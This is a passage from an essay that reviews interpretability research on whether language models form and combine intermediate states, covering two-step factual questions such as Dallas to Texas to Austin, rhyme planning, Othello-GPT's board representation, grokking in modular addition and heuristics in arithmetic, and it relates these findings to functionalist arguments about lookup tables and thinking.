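A table of finished answers can give the capital of the state that contains Dallas without storing the intermediate answer, Texas. Suppose a country has 50 states with 20 towns each, and people ask ten questions about the state that contains a given town, such as what its capital is or who governs it. The table needs 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 entries. A system that first finds the state needs only 1,000 entries pairing towns with states and 500 facts about states. When a state elects a new governor, someone must rewrite twenty entries in the table but only one in the two-step system. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, which is that if a language model recalls complex facts whole, correcting a simple fact won't correct the complex facts that depend on it.

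Reading "Texas" from a model's activations shows only that this internal state is present, while changing it to "California" tests whether the model uses it. To show that internal states combine, as functionalists require, researchers need a second one, such as a state representing what the question asks for. Replacing "Texas" with "California" should then produce Sacramento if the question asks for the capital, but Los Angeles if it asks for the largest city.

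A correct answer does not by itself show that the model found the intermediate answer. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model may have learned to go directly from one to the other.

### Early searches for the bridge entity

Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 unfinished sentences of 52 types. One sentence was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother's name, Lula.

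To look for Stevie Wonder, the researchers took the activation at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. They then checked whether the first token of his name was more probable than in a similar sentence about the singer of "Thriller". This would happen half the time by chance, and in the smallest model it happened 71 per cent of the time at the best layer. When the comparison sentence instead kept the song and changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the best figure was 63 per cent. These results show that the bridge entity is often present, though not very clearly.

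The evidence that the models used the intermediate answer was weaker. The researchers made Stevie Wonder's name more probable at that place and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent again expected by chance.

One effect occurred in 70 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent, so if they were unrelated we would expect both in 42 per cent. Both occurred together in about 40 per cent. This is above the 25 per cent chance level, but it is not evidence that the models use the bridge entity on the same questions for which they recall it. Results varied widely between question types, and for up to 23 per cent of the types, both effects occurred in more than 80 per cent of cases. Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity but not at using it.

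Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six models, including LLaMA 3 70B, with a set of 82,020 questions. One question is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity, or unstated intermediate answer, is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. To read a model's activations using the model itself, they took the activation at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and inserted it into a new text, in place of the last item in a list of names with short descriptions. If the model went on to write about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present.

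The bridge entity, which is the unstated intermediate answer, was detected in 41 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. It was usually found in early layers, and the final answer only in later ones. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer at layer 17. We would expect this order if the model worked in two steps.

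The bridge entity was present in LLaMA 2 13B's activations for 49 per cent of the questions it answered correctly and 48 per cent of those it got wrong despite being able to answer each step separately. In Pythia 6.9B, it was present slightly more often when the answer was wrong. So a model can have the bridge entity in its activations and still fail to use it.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the intermediate answer sometimes appears too late. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, and the facts needed for the second step may be in layers the run has already passed. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same place in the same question, and let the run continue. For up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, they found a pair of layers for which this produced the right answer.

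That figure is generous, because it counts a question as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs to try. The copied activation also contains much more than the bridge entity. The experiment supports the explanation that the model runs out of suitable layers, but it doesn't show that the bridge entity itself fixed the answers.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between models' recall of single facts and their ability to compose them. It also cites further evidence that higher layers often do not use a bridge entity that earlier layers retrieved correctly.

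### Memorised shortcuts

Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer without the bridge entity. They left out parts of each question and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. If a model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", they discarded the question for that model. This removed between 10 and 14 per cent of the questions. But a model might have memorised an answer that it can recall only when given the whole question, and the filter would not detect this.

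Another approach is to look at what the model could have learned from its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Olympics were in Los Angeles. A model could answer correctly without recalling the year, because texts about Johansson often mention the United States. When questions were selected to exclude such shortcuts, models could still combine some facts without writing out the steps, but their success varied sharply with the type of question. They did better when they wrote the steps out.

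Testing a model on combinations of facts absent from its training data looks like a more decisive control, since it cannot have memorised those answers. Models often fail this test. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that it helps to add a simple exercise to training, in which the model learns to map each bridge entity to itself, such as outputting Texas when given Texas. With this exercise, even a single-layer transformer succeeded on unseen combinations.

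This success is weak evidence of two steps, because a single layer has hardly any room to find the bridge entity and then use it. Lin and colleagues' analysis indicates that the extra exercise leads the network to associate the subject directly with the answer. In larger language models that they trained further, correct answers also correlated with a direct association. So even success on new combinations doesn't show that a model has formed an intermediate state. A network may arrange what it learns about Dallas and Texas so that facts about one carry over to the other, without working out each time that Dallas is in Texas.

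The order in which entities become readable across a model's layers is also less informative than it seemed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B on questions with up to four steps and casts doubt on whether models take the steps in order, layer by layer. If the final answer can appear before a bridge entity does, the bridge entity may sometimes be a by-product, and researchers have to change it to find out whether the answer depends on it.

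### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made such changes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had gone directly from Dallas to Austin.

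Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute made up of 30 million artificial units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as text about Texas. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others while the substitute processed the question, and sorted the important features into groups by hand.

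In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that made the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group together favoured "Austin". The diagram also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the replacement model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features reduced activity in the Texas features but hardly changed the name-a-capital features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features reduced activity in the name-a-capital features but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

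They then identified features for California from a similar text about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas text and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that weren't US states sometimes required a much stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fitted less naturally into how the model was processing the question.

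So the model used an intermediate state for Texas on this question. The experiments are also good evidence that this state combined with another one, because the researchers could change the Texas features or the "capital" features while leaving the other group largely alone, and the answer depended on both. A table with one row for Dallas and its state capital would have no separate Texas entry to replace. One of the Texas features also responds to text about law and government in Texas, so the group isn't just a record of the word "Dallas". The shortcut doesn't undermine this, since a person who half remembers that the answer is Austin may also work it out.

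An experiment with opposites provides further evidence that Claude combines internal states. Claude completed sentences in English, French and Chinese by giving the opposite of "small". The researchers separately changed the features for the operation, the word and the language. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made Claude give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the sentence used, even though the replacement features came from an English sentence. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. A table would need a separate row for every combination of operation, word and language, and no single change would have the right effect on all of them.

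The synonym features changed the answer only when they were at least about four times as active as normal, and the researchers used six times. This raises the usual worry that a model would never produce such activations by itself. Changes to features elsewhere in the model are weaker evidence than changes to its answers, because the method of intervention guarantees some of the effects that the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the answers as the most important check.

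The researchers also acknowledge that they explain little of the model. Their replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so they add correction terms that they cannot interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. In the French version of the experiment with opposites, an important interaction seemed to work by changing those patterns, so their method could not trace it.

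The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku could combine two facts in one forward pass, but not how often it did so.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for an intermediate state that lasts while a model writes several words. They gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

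Before the model had written any of the second line of a rhyme, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". Changing the features at any other position had no such effect.

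The rhyme also influenced earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped activate features that promote comparisons, which raised the probability of the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that suited "habit".

In a further test, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the next line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began with the moon casting its gentle light. The model continued with the path of a lone white rabbit when "rabbit" was added, and with a meadow when "green" was added. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the planned word could determine the ending even when it spoiled the rhyme. In a poem about boxes of books, the same "rabbit" features led to a line about stories that make pages hop, so the planned word combined with the poem's subject to produce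 the line.

This example shows succession as well as combination, because a state formed at one moment affected a series of later ones. Block's lookup table could print the same couplet, but it would have no separate state for the rhyme while printing the line. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the replacement model used to study it may have lacked the features needed to detect the plan.

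### Changing the intermediate answer in newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the best available figures on how often newer models use a bridge entity. It covers several Claude models, chiefly Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use. The paper compares part of the models' activations to one, but its experiments on two-step questions don't depend on that comparison.

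They first find, for each token and each layer, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. To calculate these directions, they measure how small changes in an activation affect the model's final activations, and average the results over a thousand ordinary texts. They average because they want directions that stand for a concept in general, not for whatever the model is producing in one text.

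A typical test used the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The researchers found "spider" in the middle layers, although the model never wrote it. They then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If an activation h contains an amount p of the spider direction and an amount q of the ant direction, the new activation is

h_patched = h + (q − p)v_spider + (p − q)v_ant

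Everything else in the activation stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers tested this method on fifty two-step questions, choosing replacements at random from the same category. It changed the model's top answer to the one that fitted the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures show how often changing the intermediate state redirected the answer, not how many two-step questions the models can answer. Where the method failed, the model may have used a shortcut, or the chosen direction may not have matched how the model represents the intermediate answer.

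A successful exchange is stronger evidence against a shortcut than a correct answer is. If the words "spins webs" led straight to 8, changing "spider" to "ant" should have made little difference. The researchers are also less likely to have found a state that the model doesn't normally use, because they calculated the directions from ordinary text instead of training them to change these answers.

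Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the spider direction already includes some of the answer, 8, and the ant direction some of 6. They exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which each exchange had an effect. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has found the number of legs.

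They also identified bridge entities by averaging activations over sentences that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different things about it. This helps to rule out a table that only copies the words of a question into separate registers, because two descriptions of the same animal would have nothing in common in such a table. The researchers split each average into a part made up of their token directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part redirected 61 per cent of answers, although it accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the average. Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also held the token directions for that entity fixed.

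The clearest evidence of combination comes from a test in which the researchers replaced France with China in sentences about France's capital, language and continent. The model answered correctly for China each time. No single stored answer could have caused all three changes, so the China state must have had a different effect depending on the subject of the sentence, as the definition of interaction requires.

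This worked less often across a wider range of cases. The researchers tried four categories (countries, animals, months and number words) with four questions about each. They redirected the answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present. So the evidence for combination is strong for some kinds of fact but inconsistent overall.

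### When the model has the information but doesn't use it

Gurnee and colleagues also found cases in which a state was present but had no effect on the task. They showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about as easy to find in the activations in all three tasks. Across eight such passages, the exchange nearly always changed the answers to the questions but had almost no effect on the continuation.

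The model evidently had some other way of staying in Spanish. People can also keep speaking a language without thinking about which one it is, so this doesn't show that the model lacks the right kind of states.

The researchers then removed many of these states at once. At each position in the text, they deleted the ten most active token directions, apart from those for words the model was about to produce, across a range of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the widest deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the model remained almost as good at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. This contrast suggests that the states are much more important for combining facts than for simpler tasks, although deleting so much might also damage the model in other ways. The deletion harmed performance on mathematical problems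 less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the missing states.

The method can find "spider", "legs" and "eight" in an activation but not how the model relates them, a gap that matters to functionalists. It also identifies only concepts named by a single token. Outsiders cannot inspect these Claude models either. *J-Space*, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face published to explain the research, reproduces a small example on an open model. This is helpful but far from an independent check of the main results.

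### Small transformers trained only on answers

Training a transformer to give correct answers doesn't guarantee that it will form the intermediate states a person would expect. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, provides a small test of this. The input is four numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer comes from these steps:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

y = z₃ mod 8

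"Mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. If the input is 1, 1, 2, 1, then z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5, and the answer y is 5.

Belay built some transformers in two stages and trained them on the correct intermediate values as well as the answers. The second stage received only z₂ and d. When he replaced z₂, z₃ changed as the formula requires, so these models did contain z₂ and combine it with d to produce z₃. But the design gave them no other way to reach the answer, so the result shows only that transformers can work this way.

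He also trained three ordinary transformers on the answers alone, and all three learned the task perfectly. He examined one of them with linear probes, found no intermediate state that met his standard, and so didn't try an intervention. This experiment therefore doesn't show that an intermediate state was present, used or combined with another, though there may have been one, because a linear probe can miss a state that the network encodes in a more complicated form.

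There is also a mathematical reason why a network trained only on answers might not form z₂. The answer depends only on the remainder when 5(a + b + c) + d is divided by 8. For example, changing z₂ from 4 to 12 changes z₃ from 5 to 13, but the answer is 5 either way. The network therefore doesn't need to distinguish 4 from 12, and could add all four numbers together without first finding the sum of three. It might still compute something in stages other than those in Belay's formula.

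## Board games and arithmetic: composed steps or many shallow rules

A network trained only on correct answers may learn to compute them in steps, forming a few intermediate states and using each for many purposes, as the adding program uses s with any value of c. Or it may hardly use steps and instead rely on many heuristics, narrow rules that each respond to a local pattern in the input and raise or lower the scores of certain outputs. Researchers have often compared these two possibilities using board games and arithmetic, because people can work out the correct intermediate states in them.

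### Two ways to add

Children learn to add 36 and 59 in composed steps. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. The carry is an intermediate state that the last step uses in the same way whatever the other digits are, so a child who forgets it always gets an answer that is ten too small.

We can imagine a machine that adds the same numbers by counting votes. It has two kinds of rule:

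- There is a last-digit rule for each pair of last digits. The rule for 6 and 9 gives a vote to every answer that ends in 5.
- There is a size rule for each pair of numbers rounded to the nearest ten. It gives a vote to ten neighbouring answers, from five below the sum of the rounded numbers to four above it. Since 36 and 59 round to 40 and 60, the answers from 95 to 104 get a vote.

Only 95 gets both votes, so the machine answers 95.

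For numbers from 0 to 99, the machine needs 100 last-digit rules and 121 size rules, while a table would need 10,000 rows. It is always right when one of the numbers is a multiple of ten, because rounding the other number keeps the correct total within the range that gets size votes. Someone who tested it only on such sums would think it had learned to add. But 34 and 53 round to 30 and 50, so the size votes go to the answers from 75 to 84, and the machine answers 77 instead of 87. It gets three quarters of the 10,000 sums right.

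The machine's votes interact in the sense defined earlier, although it has no carry that anyone could change. A vote for answers ending in 5 leads to 95 when combined with one size vote and to 35 when combined with another. Heuristics can therefore combine, but the machine lacks succession because its votes lead directly to an answer and no rule uses another rule's output.

### A board decoded from lists of moves

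In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed, but not its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the eight-layer transformer that Yetman cites, only on such lists. Each move was one of sixty tokens, and nothing indicated that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were neighbours. Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the share of the network's top predictions that were illegal from 93 per cent to almost zero.

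Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations. A linear probe misread more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A more flexible probe misread only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but about 26 per cent when applied to an untrained network.

To find out whether the network used this information, they chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They had to repeat the change at several layers, because otherwise later layers partly restored the original. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions measured against the same boards.

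In another 1,000 tests, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, so a lookup tree of every possible game would have no node for it. The edits still reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The tests are also evidence of interaction. Turning over one disc changes whether a move is legal only if other discs are in the right places, so the effect of an edit depended on the rest of the board.

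A state that only a flexible probe can find is somewhat suspect, because a sufficiently flexible map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed much of this worry by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe was then right about 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

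The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one direction to the activations at each layer, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors. When they made an occupied square look empty, the predictions averaged 0.02 errors.

The network probably doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about halfway through the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game, few empty squares are left and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the board at that stage still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it.

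In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the search with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways, and they call this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. The agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one network's design, but the edits remain better evidence that a network uses its representation of the board.

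### How the network works out the board

A person following a game of Othello flips the trapped discs after each move, so the board is always up to date. Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time within a forward pass because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it has only eight layers and a game can last up to sixty moves.

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's neurons in 2024 concluded that it probably pieces the board together from many independent local rules. One neuron, for example, becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. The researchers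 could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm for working out the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites their work as evidence that Othello-GPT's model of the game is fragmented.

But a network can compute a state piecemeal and still use it as a single state. The adder built from two tables did this with its intermediate sum, and Othello-GPT seems similar. Hundreds of local rules may determine who owns a disc, but when an experimenter changes the represented owner, the predicted moves change accordingly.

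### Whether different routes lead to the same board

Two openings can reach the same position by playing the moves in a different order. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both, while a network that only reacts to patterns in the list of moves may not.

Checking that each predicted move is legal is a poor test of whether a model keeps track of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no record of earlier moves, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

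They therefore devised two tests. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the network finds continuations that are legal from only one of them. They applied both tests to the network trained on random games and to another that Li and colleagues had trained on only about 140,000 human championship games. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves to see whether it could continue from there.

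| Result | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is legal | 99.99% | 94.83% |
| Allows the same continuations from the same board | 98% | 0% |
| Finds the real differences between two boards | 100% | 27% |
| Completes a legal game after random changes to 10% of its moves | 97% | 5% |

The network trained on random games seems to use hundreds of local rules, and it passes both tests almost perfectly. So local rules can produce nearly the same internal state for every sequence of moves that reaches the same position. The network trained on championship games represents the board much less coherently, although a probe can read many of its squares too.

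These tests examine only a network's outputs, so a complete lookup tree would pass them. In the seven-node tree, the inputs "0, 1" and "1, 0" led to different nodes with identical replies. The tests are still useful because no network of this size could contain a tree of all Othello games, so a real network has to pass them by some other means. The result also depends partly on what counts as allowing a move. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* describes this threshold as sensitive and proposes a method that avoids it.

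Three transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan did worse. When asked for turn-by-turn directions between two of the city's 4,580 intersections, they gave possible routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. A probe could read the taxi's current position from their activations more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet the best of the three passed the compression test for only half of the positions tested, and the other two for 10 per cent or less. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the best network's directions, it contained streets that passed over other streets and streets labelled north-west that ran east. The network trained on shortest routes also performed badly after detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with the legal turns it ranked lowest, the share of possible routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent.

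GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people. But it often accepted a statement after one description of a seating arrangement and rejected the same statement after an equivalent description. This inconsistency makes it less likely that any intermediate states in GPT-4 depended only on the arrangement and not on the wording. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 had no such states, since people also sometimes fail to see that two descriptions fit the same facts.

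### What a network falls back on in a new task

A person who can see an Othello board can count the black discs as well as find legal moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained to predict moves could use the board for a new task.

The researchers randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few labelled games, and checked the labels it predicted for other games. If the network had learned to use the board, it should give the same label to games with the same board, and often different labels to games with different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for keeping the same boards together and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had given the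 network no advantage in using the board.

The networks tended to give similar labels to boards with the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained Mamba, a non-transformer network, to reproduce the whole board. Many of its boards were wrong, but the errors often left the set of legal moves unchanged. Mamba recovered only as much of the board as it needed for the task it had learned first.

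In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Researchers searched for a formula that summarised the network's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One involved only the cosine of a cosine of the first mass. The same search found the correct formula every time for a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

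These results are consistent with the experiments in which researchers edited a network's representation of the board. Editing shows which states a network uses in a task it has already learned, while further training shows what is easiest for it to use in the next task. A network might represent the board well and still learn the labels more easily from something else. But if it can use its board representation for only one purpose, that representation is a poor candidate for a belief, because a belief can combine with many different desires.

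Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, but choosing good moves may require a longer series of steps. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program based on a transformer. They found that it represents its own future best moves within a single forward pass, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. This looks like succession, because a state representing a later move helps determine the current move.

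### A network that stops memorising

The clearest example of a trained network using a single algorithm comes from modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a network could easily store all the answers.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes how small transformers learned this task from examples. At first, a network got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the new sums right, an effect researchers call grokking. Millière and Buckner explain that the network had learned to turn each number into a rotation and combine the rotations.

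A dial with 113 marks shows why this works. The marks are about 3.186 degrees apart, so 55 marks is a turn of 175.22 degrees and 71 marks is a turn of 226.19 degrees. Together they make 401.42 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.42 degrees, the position of mark 13.

The network does not have an actual dial, but it can represent an angle by its sine and cosine and combine two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

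cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between neighbouring marks. The terms for a and b are intermediate states that combine to give the position of their sum. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), summed over several dials k that turn at different speeds

The correct c gives a cosine of 1 on every dial. On the slowest dial, 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as high as 13, but on a dial that turns forty times as fast, they score −0.61. So the clean algorithm also ends by adding votes for different answers. Its votes are less shallow than the imaginary machine's because they all depend on a state that represents the sum.

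*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* also used the speeds, or frequencies, to follow the algorithm as it formed. It measured the network's errors with only the important frequencies kept, and again with only those removed. Both measures improved smoothly before the sudden jump in accuracy. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises the three phases as memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers still interferes with the general method during the second phase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise attributes the jump to the network completing the general circuit and then removing the memorising parts.

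*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a change from rote memorisation to "principled understanding", though "understanding" is a strong term for a network that does only one kind of sum. The network gave the same correct answers on the training examples throughout, but it first produced them with something like a table and later with something like a calculation. This is a small, real counterpart to Block's thought experiment, except that the table here was incomplete and its gaps showed up on new sums.

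Even this simple task has more than one solution. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks using either of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Clock resembles how people read a clock. Pizza was unfamiliar to the researchers, but they could still make sense of it. A requirement that a thinker compute in stages should allow both.

### Arithmetic in language models

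A network trained only on arithmetic may learn a cleaner method than one trained on general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four general language models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J) as they completed short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =".

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of this computation. The researchers classified 91 per cent of these neurons as following recognisable rules. One neuron was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons might respond when the first number is even, or when the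 result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number.

Several rules can together narrow down the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule gives it. A rule favouring answers from 150 to 180 leaves 31 numbers. If a second rule favoured answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both, and a third rule favouring answers below 165 would leave only 158.

To test whether the models depended on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that implemented one type of rule. Accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. A model often still got the answer right because other rules also supported it. Sums it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than sums it got right, but those neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer, so its mistakes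 did not come from having too few rules.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums. They also followed Pythia through its training and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, whereas in modular addition the general algorithm replaced memorisation. They acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves, and that the models received numbers such as 226 as single tokens. A model that received the digits separately might do something closer to the method children learn. *Clustering and Alignment* describes work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers trained on multi-digit addition work on the digits in parallel and use different algorithms for different positions.

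In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get the exact answer. The imaginary voting machine is a crude version of this method. A model using the method can avoid the machine's mistakes if its estimate is accurate enough to leave only one number with the right last digit. It does not need to carry, which fits the finding that deleting an apparent carry state in Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected its additions.

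*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives an account that sounds quite different from one based on heuristics, but the two may describe parts of the same process. Adding angles on a dial with ten marks gives the last digit of a sum. The marks for 6 and 9 are at 216 and 324 degrees, which add up to one full turn and 180 degrees, the position of 5. A rule for answers ending in 5 could take this position as its input. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that models they trained further on arithmetic represent numbers with repeating waves. Nikankin and colleagues similarly think these waves are only part of the mechanism, because many heuristics rely on such representations.

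### When rules are too shallow

A criterion for thinking should not require a single general algorithm, because people also use heuristics. Suppose someone has to choose between 1,512, 1,517 and 15,120 as the product of 36 and 42. She might rule out 1,517 because the product of two even numbers is even, and 15,120 because the answer should be near 40 × 40. Neither rule is enough by itself, and she never multiplies 36 by 42, but we would still say she was thinking.

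It also doesn't matter that each heuristic is narrow. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180 has to combine information about both numbers, since neither 226 nor 68 alone determines whether the answer is in that range. Its activity represents something about the result and affects the output together with other neurons. A bag of such heuristics therefore differs from a list of finished answers and from the network with one unit per row, in which a single unit supplied the whole answer.

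A bag of heuristics is too shallow when every rule responds directly to the input and affects only the scores of the outputs. The voting machine works this way, and so, roughly, did ELIZA, which responded to keywords. The rules' effects may combine, but no rule uses another rule's result. Anna, by contrast, concludes from the bell that the van has come, then uses that conclusion to decide what to do.

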